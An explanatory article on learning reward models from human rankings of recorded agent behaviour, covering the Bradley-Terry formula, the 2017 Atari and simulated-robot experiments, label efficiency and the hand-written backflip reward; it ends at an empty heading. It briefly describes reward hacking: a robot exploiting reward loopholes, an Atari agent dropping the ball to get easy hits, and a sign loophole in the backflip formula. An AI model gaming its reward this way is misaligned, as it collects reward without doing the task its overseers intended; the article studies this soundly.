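# Learning reward models from human rankings of recorded agent behaviour

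## How a reward can be learned from ranked recordings

Learning a reward from ranked recordings is a way to give an AI agent a goal that nobody knows how to write as a formula. People watch short recordings of the agent's behaviour and say which is better. A neural network learns to predict their answers by assigning a number to each step of behaviour, and the agent then practises until its behaviour earns high numbers. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is best known for its use in training language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to two groups that began independently in 2011, one of them working on robots.

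*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) uses the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Almost anyone can tell a well-scrambled egg from a burnt one, but the robot's programmer has to express the difference in terms of what the robot's sensors measure. A robot rewarded for heat in the pan might burn the egg, and one rewarded for moving the spatula might stir an empty pan. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent exploits a loophole in the reward formula to collect a high reward without doing the task.

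### Three ways to state a goal

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as a motor command. Its *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions. A *rollout*, which many papers call a trajectory, is one recorded run of a policy. A *clip* is a short stretch of a rollout, shown as video to a *labeller*, the person who judges it. A *reward function* gives each step a number. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries different actions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these numbers, which are the algorithm's only information about the goal.

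The most direct way to state a goal is to write the reward function by hand, as a formula or a program. A *hand-written reward* takes no human time once it exists, and it works well where success is easy to measure, such as by a video game's score. For the egg, it has the problem just described.

People can also watch recordings and give each one a score, or *rating*. In the simplest arrangement, the score is the reward. Christiano and colleagues point out that this would take far too much human time for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, because somebody would have to watch all of it. Labellers also have to use the scale consistently, so that "seven out of ten" means the same thing at the first clip as at the last, and the same thing to each of them.

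The remaining option is to put recordings in order from worst to best. A *ranking* of two recordings is a *comparison*, which states which one is better. A longer ranking can be broken down into comparisons, so ranking five recordings gives ten. The labeller doesn't need a scale, but each answer carries little information because it doesn't show how much better one recording is. The labeller would answer "the left one is better" whether the left egg is slightly creamier or the right one is burnt.

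Whether people rate recordings or rank them, they judge only a small part of the agent's behaviour. The usual solution is to use their judgements to learn a reward function, called a *reward model*, which then scores the agent's behaviour automatically during training.

A person could also demonstrate the task, but this requires more expertise than ranking recordings. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) order the options from most to least expertise required: attaching a reward to every possible situation, demonstrating a solution, correcting an attempt by the agent, and ranking two attempts. Some robots also have bodies so unlike a human's that nobody could demonstrate the movement. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare the labeller to a sports coach, who usually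 cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful feedback. Similarly, an agent that learns from a person's judgements can become better at the task than that person, which is hard to achieve by copying demonstrations.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how a person's hidden standards lead to the answers that the person gives. This assumption is the *preference model*, and the most common one is the Bradley-Terry model. Let R₁ be the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts for the steps of clip 1 (its *partial return*), and R₂ the same sum for clip 2. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers clip 1 is

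P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the sums. The probability is one half when the sums are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the difference grows. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how likely one is to beat the other.

In training, the cross-entropy loss measures how wrong a prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's choice. Suppose the predicted sums are 2.0 for clip 1 and 1.0 for clip 2. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the labeller picks clip 1 is P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. If the labeller picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller picks clip 2, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. If the labeller judges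 the clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues average the two losses, which gives 0.81 here. This average would be smallest if the two sums were equal.

| R₁ − R₂ | Probability of preferring clip 1 | Loss if the labeller picks clip 1 | Loss if the labeller picks clip 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

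A correction step then adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss. In the example where the labeller chose clip 1, the model had given that choice a probability of 0.73, which is 0.27 short of certainty. The step therefore pushes the sum for clip 1 up and the sum for clip 2 down, each in proportion to 0.27. If the labeller had chosen clip 2, the step would have pushed the sums the other way in proportion to 0.73, so choices the model rated less likely lead to larger corrections. If the step in the clip 1 example changed each sum by exactly 0.27, the sums would become 2.27 and 0.73, and the probability for clip 1 would rise to 0.82.

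The step changes the neural network's weights, which also compute the reward for every other moment of footage, so clips that resemble clip 1 gain reward too. Hundreds of answers can therefore shape the reward for behaviour that nobody has judged. However, a single comparison doesn't show which moment of a clip earned the preference. If the robot lowers the heat and drops a spoon in the same winning clip, both actions get some of the credit, and only further comparisons, with spoons dropped in losing clips, can separate their effects.

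The formula rests on assumptions that can fail. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect some two dozen ways of deriving it. One of the simplest, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1955, requires only that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B at odds of 2.7 to 1, and B to C at the same odds, they must prefer A to C at about 7.3 to 1. The model therefore cannot represent a labeller who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Later researchers have questioned this and proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the decisions in it fall short of the best possible ones.

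### The constant that comparisons leave open

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards, so adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change it when the clips are equally long. If both clips in the example last 25 steps, adding 0.1 to every step's reward raises the sums from 2.0 and 1.0 to 4.5 and 3.5. The difference is still 1.0 and the probability is still 0.73. In general, adding c to each of k steps adds k × c to both sums, which cancels in the difference. Comparisons between equally long clips therefore cannot determine this constant, however many are collected.

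If the clips differed in length, adding the constant would change the prediction, so the labellers' answers would be evidence for or against it. If clip 2 had only 15 steps, the same addition would bring the sums to 4.5 and 2.5, and the prediction would rise to 0.88. But most experimenters cut all clips to one length, so they have to fix the constant by convention. Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards to average zero because, they write, the comparisons leave the position of the rewards "underdetermined".

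If every run lasts equally long, the constant doesn't matter, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total and the best policy stays the best. It matters when the agent's behaviour can end the run early. A positive constant then rewards the agent for each extra step, so taking longer over the egg raises its total. A negative constant penalises each step and favours a quick end, even a bad one. Setting the average reward to zero is tidy, but nothing in the labellers' answers makes it the right choice.

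### Work before 2017

The statistical method dates from 1927, when Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* addressed how to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who judges the same pair twice does not always give the same answer. He supposed that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, so the proportion of judgements favouring one specimen reveals the distance between the two typical values. In the simplest version of his law, a specimen that wins about 76 per cent of the comparisons lies one unit above its rival, where the unit is the standard deviation of the fluctuation. He also noted the earliest form of the undetermined constant, which is that the scale's origin is arbitrary and any specimen can be set to zero.

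Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley (1982) writes in *Paired Comparisons* that his interest came from taste testing, where people judge more easily if they have few samples at a time. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the same formula for chess tournaments in the late 1920s. The Bradley-Terry model differs from Thurstone's simplest version mainly in using the logistic curve instead of the normal curve, and in practice the two give very similar results.

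In one of Bradley's examples, two tasters each compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first taster preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second taster preferred it in seven. Pooling the answers made the three diets look nearly equal, although the separate results showed clear, conflicting preferences. A reward model trained as if all rankings came from one person pools them in the same way, so the reward it learns may not match any labeller's preferences.

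Thurstone's scale and the original Bradley-Terry model give each item its own number, so an item that nobody has compared has no number. An agent constantly produces new behaviour, so a reward model has to calculate each score from a description of the behaviour. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag did this in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). They had in mind swarms of small robots, where an engineer may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing what any single robot should do. The robot demonstrates a policy for a whole rollout, an expert ranks the rollout against earlier ones, and a ranking algorithm fits a weighted sum to the rankings. The robot then searches for a policy that scores well on this sum but differs from those already shown, and demonstrates it next.

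The description consisted of the share of time the robot spent in each of several hundred typical combinations of sensor and motor readings. In a simulated maze, a robot with eight infrared sensors reached the goal area after 39 demonstrations on average. A search that consulted the expert about every candidate policy, without a learned score to filter out bad ones, needed 140. In a second task, in which two simulated robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, the learned score cut the number of consultations by a factor of about ten. The "expert" in these tests was a *synthetic labeller*, a program that answers from a known measure of success, so the results show how well the method works with correct answers but not how reliably people would provide them.

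A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, asked the expert only whether each new rollout was better than the best so far. Their algorithm also chose the next rollout for its expected usefulness, taking both possible answers into account. They tested it on two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. On both, it caught up after about 15 rollouts with a method that started with an expert demonstration. The labeller was again a program. In the cancer problem, it preferred the treatment that left the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months.

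Watching whole rollouts is slow, and judging a long recording as a whole reveals little about which part was good. Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used short runs instead, often of just ten steps. The expert compared two runs that began from the same situation and chose the one closer to the desired behaviour. The method inferred a hidden target policy rather than a reward, and used a normal curve, as Thurstone had, to allow for mistakes on close pairs. On the hill-driving problem, 50 well-chosen comparisons did as well as more than 500 random ones, because random pairs often looked almost alike, but on a bicycle-balancing problem careful choice gained hardly anything. Here too a program gave the answers, and it followed the same error model that the learning method assumed, so the test strongly favoured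 the method.

Akrour and colleagues observed in 2014 that the two approaches had opposite weaknesses. Long rollouts gave the expert more chances to misjudge, while short runs from a common start required somebody to know in advance which starting situations were worth looking at. They kept the long rollouts and modelled the mistakes, assuming that a user errs only when two rollouts are close in quality. In tests on a grid of 25 squares, the simulated user unexpectedly made more mistakes when the learning program assumed a less competent user. Under that assumption the program learned more slowly, so it kept offering poor rollouts that were hard to tell apart. They also taught a real humanoid robot, the Nao, simple movements such as raising a hand. This took 10 comparisons when the task had 13 possible states and 24 when it had 20.

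All these systems described behaviour with a short list of features and learned a weight for each. Wilson's policies used features chosen by hand, such as a car's position and speed and powers of those values, and the 2014 pole-balancing test used nine preset ones. Christiano and colleagues describe the features in Akrour's work as hand-coded too, but in the 2011 and 2012 papers a clustering algorithm extracted them from the robot's own logs. Learning weights for a list of features suits a task like driving a car up a hill better than a video game seen as raw images. Christiano and colleagues instead had a neural network learn the reward from the observations themselves, and trained it on many more comparisons. They used clips of one to two seconds, and estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human effort.

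## The 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues, a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind, tried the method on fifteen tasks that researchers already used to measure progress in reinforcement learning. Eight involved simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, including a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and an arm reaching for a target. The other seven were Atari games. Each task came with a game score or a hand-written reward, which the team hid from the agent and used only to measure how well the agent had learned the goal from comparisons.

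The team removed clues to the goal that didn't come from human comparisons. In the standard robot tasks, a run can end when the robot falls over, which reveals something about the goal, so the team removed these early endings. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. Comparisons leave an added constant in the reward undetermined, and removing the early endings also kept that constant from affecting the agent's behaviour.

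### Three processes at once

Training consisted of three processes that ran side by side:

- The policy acted in the game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
- Software cut pairs of clips from the resulting rollouts and sent them to a labeller, who compared them.
- A training program refitted the reward model to the comparisons gathered so far.

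The agent kept training while the labeller worked, and the labeller kept seeing its recent behaviour, including any new way of earning reward without doing the task. The agents did much worse when the team instead gathered all the comparisons at the start.

Labellers first compared clips of the agent's random behaviour, before it had learned anything. They made 500 of these early comparisons on each Atari game, and a quarter of the total on each robot task. The rate of comparisons then fell gradually, and on Atari it had halved after 5 million frames. The team wanted a good reward model from the start, but also needed comparisons from situations that the agent reached later. Tests in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark built on synthetic labellers, showed no big gain from such a schedule over a steady rate.

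The reward model keeps changing during training, so a move that earns a high reward early on may earn a low one later. The team therefore chose reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from the agent's most recent experience and then discard it. These algorithms work well with a changing reward, but the agent needs a lot of practice.

The reward model was an ensemble of three neural networks. Each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, with some repeated and others left out, so the networks learned slightly different rewards. The software put their outputs on a common scale and gave the agent the average. Disagreement among the networks suggested that the comparisons so far had not settled the reward, so the team used it to choose which clips to show next.

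The preference model also had to allow for slips. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller almost never picks the worse clip when the difference is large. Real people press the wrong key at some steady rate, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. If P is the Bradley-Terry probability, the predicted probability becomes

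P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.9P + 0.05.

In the earlier example, where the predicted sums were 2.0 and 1.0, the probability that the labeller picks clip 1 falls only from 0.73 to 0.71. The effect is much larger when the predicted sums are further apart. If they differ by 4 and the labeller picks the clip with the lower sum, the loss falls from 4.02 to 2.72, and the size of its gradient with respect to each sum falls from 0.98 to 0.24. An answer that contradicts a confident prediction is therefore treated as a probable mistake and changes the reward model little. The drawback is that a correct answer has just as little effect when the reward model is confidently wrong.

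The assumption that 10% of answers are random was roughly right. In a follow-up to the 2017 work, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) observed mistakes in 5 to 10% of their contractors' answers. Random answers are right half the time, so 10% random answers would mean 5% mistakes, the low end of that range.

### The labellers' job

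Most labellers were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. They saw two clips side by side, with four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), reproduces the labelling screen. Labellers could use the arrow keys instead of the buttons, and answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average.

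The software used pairs marked "tie" in training and discarded those marked "can't tell". Both options seem useful. In *B-Pref*, when a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, a synthetic labeller that declared ties or skipped similar pairs produced better results than one that always named the correct winner.

Labellers were instructed to pick the clip in which better things happen, and the instructions included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Labellers were to ignore whether one agent had more lives left or had reached a later level. They were to treat a clip that began just after the agent had died as average play, but a clip that showed the death as bad. This rule suits the preference model, in which each answer depends on the rewards of the steps inside the clip. A labeller who favoured a clip because the agent was already on a later level would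 be crediting those steps with earlier progress.

The instructions for the robots were more detailed and gave criteria in order of priority. For the hopper, labellers first had to compare how far the body moved to the right in each clip, and compare its height only if the distances were roughly equal. For the reaching arm, they had to prefer a steady medium distance from the target to being near for half the clip and far for the other half. A sum of rewards can express this preference if the penalty grows with the square of the distance. Distances of 0 and 2 then give a total penalty of 0 + 4 = 4, while distances of 1 and 1 give 1 + 1 = 2.

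Because the criteria were so detailed, the team could check the results against the benchmark's own reward. With such criteria, the benchmark experiments tested whether people can apply a stated standard to short videos, which is easier than conveying a goal that nobody has put into words. The team tested that harder case separately, with new behaviours such as a backflip.

The original robot rewards subtracted points for large motor forces, but the team dropped this penalty because a person watching the clips could not see the forces.

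Atari labellers had to play the game for five minutes before judging clips of it, because a newcomer often cannot tell from short clips what a game is about. They used loose criteria, such as that shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad.

### How well it worked

| | Robot tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
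| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Value of human answers | From half as efficient as synthetic ones to equal | Often like 40% fewer synthetic ones |
| Training runs with human answers | 1 per task | 1 per game |
| Training runs with synthetic answers | 5 per task | 3 per game |

The labelling took 30 minutes to 5 hours per task. An Atari agent practised for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second. The 5,500 pairs of clips covered at most 275,000 of those steps, or about 0.55%. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that cutting the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns, since human time was no longer much more expensive than computer time. Their conclusion holds for simulated agents that are cheap to train and don't need expert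 labellers.

On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the hand-written reward, although their progress was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic answers, they did slightly better than with the hand-written reward. The team tentatively suggests that this is because the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes before success, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier.

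The Atari results were more mixed. With synthetic answers, 3,300 comparisons were enough for agents to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert, they learned more slowly but eventually came close. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a good deal but never caught up. Leike and colleagues are harsher in their announcement, listing Breakout and Qbert as games where the system "failed to work at all".

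Synthetic answers always agree with the hidden score, so comparing human and synthetic results shows how much less useful human answers are. On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were as useful as 350 to 700 synthetic ones, except on the ant, where human answers did clearly better. On most Atari games, human answers did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human answers were often about as useful as 3,300 synthetic ones. In Enduro, human answers led to better driving than the game's own score did.

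Christiano and colleagues suggest three causes for the Atari gap: labellers made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run by different standards, and contractors worked at uneven rates, so that many answers concerned a narrow range of situations. Ibarz and colleagues found that labellers also sometimes wanted something other than a high score. In Pong and Breakout, their contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, and the learned reward sometimes favoured dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. Low scores caused by this behaviour are partly due to what the labellers chose to reward, and not only to the method.

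The evidence for these comparisons between people and programs is weak. Each task had only one training run with human answers, and two runs of the same reinforcement learning algorithm can differ widely by chance, so the pattern across fifteen tasks is more reliable than the result on any one. Because time was short, one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked, did the labelling for the reaching arm and the "cheetah", a running robot. On the hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

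### The failure on Qbert

In Qbert, the player hops between blocks to change the colour of each one, without jumping off the side or running into an enemy. With human answers, the agent never learned to beat the first level. With synthetic answers, it scored about 5,000 points after 3,300 comparisons and about 13,000 after 5,500, according to figures collected by Ibarz and colleagues. The agent and the reward model could evidently learn the game from comparisons, so the human answers are the most likely cause of the failure, although a single unlucky run could also have contributed. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge.

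Follow-up work by Ibarz and colleagues supports this. They plotted learned rewards against the true score. Over 25 steps, the length of one clip, the reward learned from synthetic answers reflected small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but the reward learned from people's answers did not. Over 1,000 steps, both tracked the score well, because small errors mattered less in a long total.

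In that study, agents trained on human answers did about as well on Qbert as agents trained on synthetic ones. But the agents began by imitating an expert player who averaged 89,000 points, and they used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. A coarse reward may be enough for an agent that can already play but not for one that starts with random moves. This explanation is a guess, because nobody separated the effects of the demonstrations from those of the algorithm.

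### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip and significantly less helpful per frame.

The team chose the clip length based on how long labellers took to answer. With very short clips, labellers needed a while to work out what was happening. With longer ones, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The team aimed for the shortest length at which this proportionality held, which was between one and two seconds. Shorter clips take almost as long to judge and provide less evidence, while each extra second of viewing adds less and less as clips get longer. The best length therefore depends on how quickly people can understand a scene, and the Qbert experiment suggests that it differs between games.

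The team also tested single frames in place of clips, only on the robot tasks and with 700 synthetic answers. The results were much worse on some tasks, and matching the performance of clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) likewise found that a four-legged walking robot learned more from comparisons of longer clips than from comparisons of single steps. Synthetic answers come from a program, which needs no time to understand a scene, so clips must have an advantage beyond being easier for people to follow. One answer about a clip carries information about many steps.

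### Which pairs to show

An agent produces far more footage than people can compare, so it would help to show them only informative pairs of clips. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, had each of the three networks predict the winner, and showed labellers the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the networks give the left clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of winning, any answer will contradict at least one prediction. If all three give 0.9, the answer will probably add no new information.

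The team also trained agents on pairs chosen at random, to test whether choosing pairs by disagreement helped. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made performance worse. The researchers call their measure a crude approximation and write that one would ideally choose pairs by the expected value of the information, meaning how much an answer is likely to improve the outcome. The two methods can favour different pairs, because the networks' predictions may differ on odd behaviour that the agent is about to abandon anyway.

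Later results are similarly uneven:

- Ibarz and colleagues found that disagreement did no better than random choice on Atari and slowed down training, so they chose clips at random.
- Lee and colleagues found that it beat random choice on a four-legged robot but brought no extra gain on two simpler bodies.
- In *B-Pref*, it also helped on the four-legged robot, even though more of the chosen pairs ended in ties. Choosing clips for variety did not help.

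Some of this may depend on how one measures uncertainty. Lee and colleagues also tried entropy, which favours pairs whose predicted probability is close to one half. But if all three networks give 0.5, the pair may be a toss-up that no answer will settle. A measure called information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual networks from the uncertainty of their combined prediction. For predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the combined probability is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. The individual uncertainties average 0.65 bits, so the gain is 0.35 bits. For three predictions of 0.5, the gain is zero.

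Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared these measures on twelve simulated tasks, using five methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and 60 synthetic answers per task. Information gain worked best overall. The two strongest methods did no better with disagreement or entropy than with random pairs. On answers from crowd-sourced human labellers, none of the five methods beat random choice, which the researchers attributed to labellers wanting different things. Even where selecting pairs by these measures produced reward models that predicted answers better, the policies trained on the different reward models performed about equally well.

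Random choice is therefore hard to beat in practice. Choosing carefully helps mainly on harder tasks and with labellers that follow one consistent standard.

### Getting by with fewer comparisons

Larger reductions in human effort have come from changing how the agent uses each answer and what it knows before the first one. Ibarz and colleagues started their agents with human demonstrations, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. On Qbert, agents given demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed agents given 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

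Lee and colleagues built a system, PEBBLE, that uses no demonstrations. They observed that the first comparisons are largely wasted, because an untrained agent moves at random and its clips are hard to judge. PEBBLE's agent therefore first practises without any labeller, earning reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already been in, so that labellers later have varied behaviour to compare. The system also keeps the agent's past experience and recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. The rewards therefore stay up to date, which allows PEBBLE to use algorithms that need much less practice.

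On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic answers did as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. With the same number of answers, an updated version of the 2017 method did worse than its own algorithm trained on the true reward. Only a few of the tests used human answers, all from the researchers themselves. They used 200 comparisons to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg.

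By 2026, some published experiments used only a handful of comparisons. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that learning from stored recordings normally takes 50 to 100 comparisons on simulated walking tasks, and about 1,000 on simulated robot-arm tasks, to match training on the true reward. Its method uses ten real comparisons to guess the answers to thousands more. A neural network trained on videos of everyday human activity turns each clip into a list of numbers, and an algorithm matches unjudged clips to similar judged ones. If the clips in a new pair resemble the winner and the loser of a judged pair, the algorithm gives the new pair the same answer.

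They also tried this on a real robot arm. With five human comparisons, the arm lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts, and with ten comparisons it opened a drawer in 7 of 10. Without the guessed answers, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts at each task. The human effort went beyond these comparisons, since somebody had also steered the arm through 50 recorded attempts at each task, half of them successful. The agents in the 2017 experiments had no such recordings to learn from.

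Most other claims about label efficiency come from tests with synthetic labellers. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most research on human preferences in robotics generates answers from a known reward function because human answers cost too much. The savings can be smaller when people answer. In a test in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers gave 400 answers about a robot opening a window, and PEBBLE performed poorly with so few. A method that started from a rough hand-written reward and learned a correction to it did better. The screen also showed the volunteers each clip's total reward as a hint, so their answers did not come from video alone.

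Researchers can also save human time by having an AI model answer in place of people. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to compare clips of a robot arm. Each answer takes computing time, and the model often gives no preference between clips that look alike, much as the labellers of 2017 could press "can't tell". Wu and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict whether the model will give an answer, and choose the next pair by multiplying that probability by the information gain. Together with a rough starting reward that the model writes as a program, this brought average success on six simulated tasks to 88.9%, 23.3 percentage points above the best earlier method that used such a model. With an earlier prompt, the model tended to pick whichever clip came second, so the researchers had it analyse each clip separately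 before comparing them.

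## The simulated backflip: comparisons against a hand-written reward

To test comparisons on a goal that had no reward yet, Christiano and colleagues taught the one-legged hopper to backflip, land upright and backflip again. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that this took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time, or under four seconds per comparison. Meanwhile, the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. If the clips lasted 1.5 seconds, as in the other robot tasks, the person saw at most 45 minutes of that practice, or about 1%.

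In a footnote to the announcement, the researchers report that they spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. A robot trained on it also managed to flip, but they found the result "a lot less elegant".

### The formula, term by term

OpenAI published the hand-written reward as a few lines of code. As an equation, it is

reward = s × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05b).

The simulator calculates the hand-written reward at every step. The code refers to the robot's sensor readings only by number, but Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, lists what each reading means in its documentation for the robot, *Hopper*.

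| Symbol | Name in the code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| s | backroll | Backward rotation speed of the torso in radians per second (negative if it rotates forwards) |
| h | height | Height of the torso in metres (1.25 at the start) |
| p | vel_act | Motor command (from −1 to 1) times rotation speed, added up over the three joints |
| b | backslide | Backward speed of the torso in metres per second |

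The term p is positive when the motors push the joints the way they are already turning, as in a powerful jump, and negative when the motors brake them. The hopper's standard reward, which is for hopping forwards, subtracts a small penalty for large motor commands.

Some sample values show what the formula rewards:

| Moment | s | h | p | b | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
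| Backflip in the air | 5 | 1.25 | 2 | 1 | 8.1 |
| The same, half a metre higher | 5 | 1.75 | 2 | 1 | 8.9 |
| Rolling backwards along the ground | 5 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Forward flip in the air | −5 | 1.25 | 2 | −1 | −7.6 |

In the second row, for instance, the bracket is 1 + 0.375 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.625, and multiplying it by 5 gives 8.1. Because the formula multiplies everything by the rotation speed, the robot earns nothing by standing tall or hopping high without turning. But height matters little once the robot turns, since rolling along the ground earns more than 80% as much as a flip in the air at the same speed.

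A step lasts 0.008 seconds by default, and a full turn is 6.28 radians, so the values of s over one turn add up to 6.28 / 0.008 = 785, however fast the robot spins. At a constant height of 1.25 metres, with p and b at zero, each turn therefore earns 785 × 1.375, or about 1,080. A slow, clean flip earns as much as a hurried one, but the robot can earn more in a run of fixed length by hurrying, because it has time for more flips. This may be one reason why the result looked less elegant, although OpenAI does not explain what was wrong with it.

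The formula has no term for landing. A robot that lands on its head loses reward only indirectly, because it has to get back on its foot before it can jump again. The formula also ignores the position of the leg and any pause between flips. A person comparing two clips can take these into account without having thought of them beforehand.

The hand-written reward has a loophole that can make it positive when the robot turns the wrong way. If the robot rotates forwards at 5 radians per second while its motors brake the joints so hard that p is −20, the bracket becomes 1 + 0.375 − 2 = −0.625. Multiplying this by −5 gives a reward of about +3.1. The robot could not exploit this for long, because braking soon stops the joints.

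### How much the backflip shows

The backflip is weak evidence that comparisons beat hand-written rewards, partly because it is a single task. Christiano and colleagues built the method, gave the feedback themselves, and judged the robot trained with it more elegant, so they may have trained it to their own taste. They also knew which robot was which, and nobody asked outsiders to compare the two blind.

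The times are also hard to compare, because two hours of writing produced a formula that anyone can reuse, while the hour of comparisons produced a neural network trained on one robot's attempts. A programmer with more practice, or another two hours, might have added a term for landing. The formula also undermines an argument in the original paper. Christiano and colleagues write that it is "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for their new behaviours, but writing one for the backflip took two hours.

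They taught agents two other new behaviours, again with their own feedback. The cheetah robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. An agent in the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them after about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it. Both results show that comparisons can convey an unusual goal, but neither was compared with a hand-written reward.

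### When human answers beat the benchmark's reward

Two of the benchmark tasks measure success better, because the agent's score in the original task doesn't depend on anyone's taste. On the "ant" task, the agent earned more of the benchmark's reward when trained with human answers than with the same number of synthetic answers calculated from that reward.

Christiano and colleagues attribute this to their instructions. They told labellers to prefer a robot that stood upright and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. An ant on its back can't move forward, so rewarding it for standing up helps it learn to walk. Researchers call extra reward for useful intermediate steps *reward shaping*. The benchmark's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the researchers who wrote the instructions, and a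 programmer could have written the same rule as code.

In Enduro, the labellers more clearly contributed something of their own. The score rises when the player passes other cars, which an agent making random moves rarely manages, so it has little to learn from. The instructions mentioned only passing cars and not being passed, but the labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing. The agent trained on their answers outperformed one that learned from the score with the same type of algorithm. However, it did only about as well as DQN, an older algorithm that could learn from the score even though it was too sparse for the other algorithm.

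These single runs suggest that people help most where the written reward measures success correctly but gives a beginner little guidance.

### The case for writing the reward by hand

At 125 steps per second, 70 hours of practice contain more than 31 million steps, and applying a formula to all of them takes almost no computation. Running a trained reward model also takes little computation, but the model needs new comparisons when the agent starts to behave in ways that its labellers haven't seen. The backflip formula gives the same reward for the same movement throughout training.

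A programmer can also check a formula by reading it. Simple arithmetic is enough to find both the missing landing and the reward for braking during a forward flip, so the programmer can correct only the faulty term without first training a robot. With a reward model, one usually has to find such errors by watching the agent and correct them with more comparisons.

Finally, a formula can use quantities that a viewer cannot see. The backflip formula uses motor effort directly, which a labeller can only guess at from the movement.

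### How experts get rewards wrong

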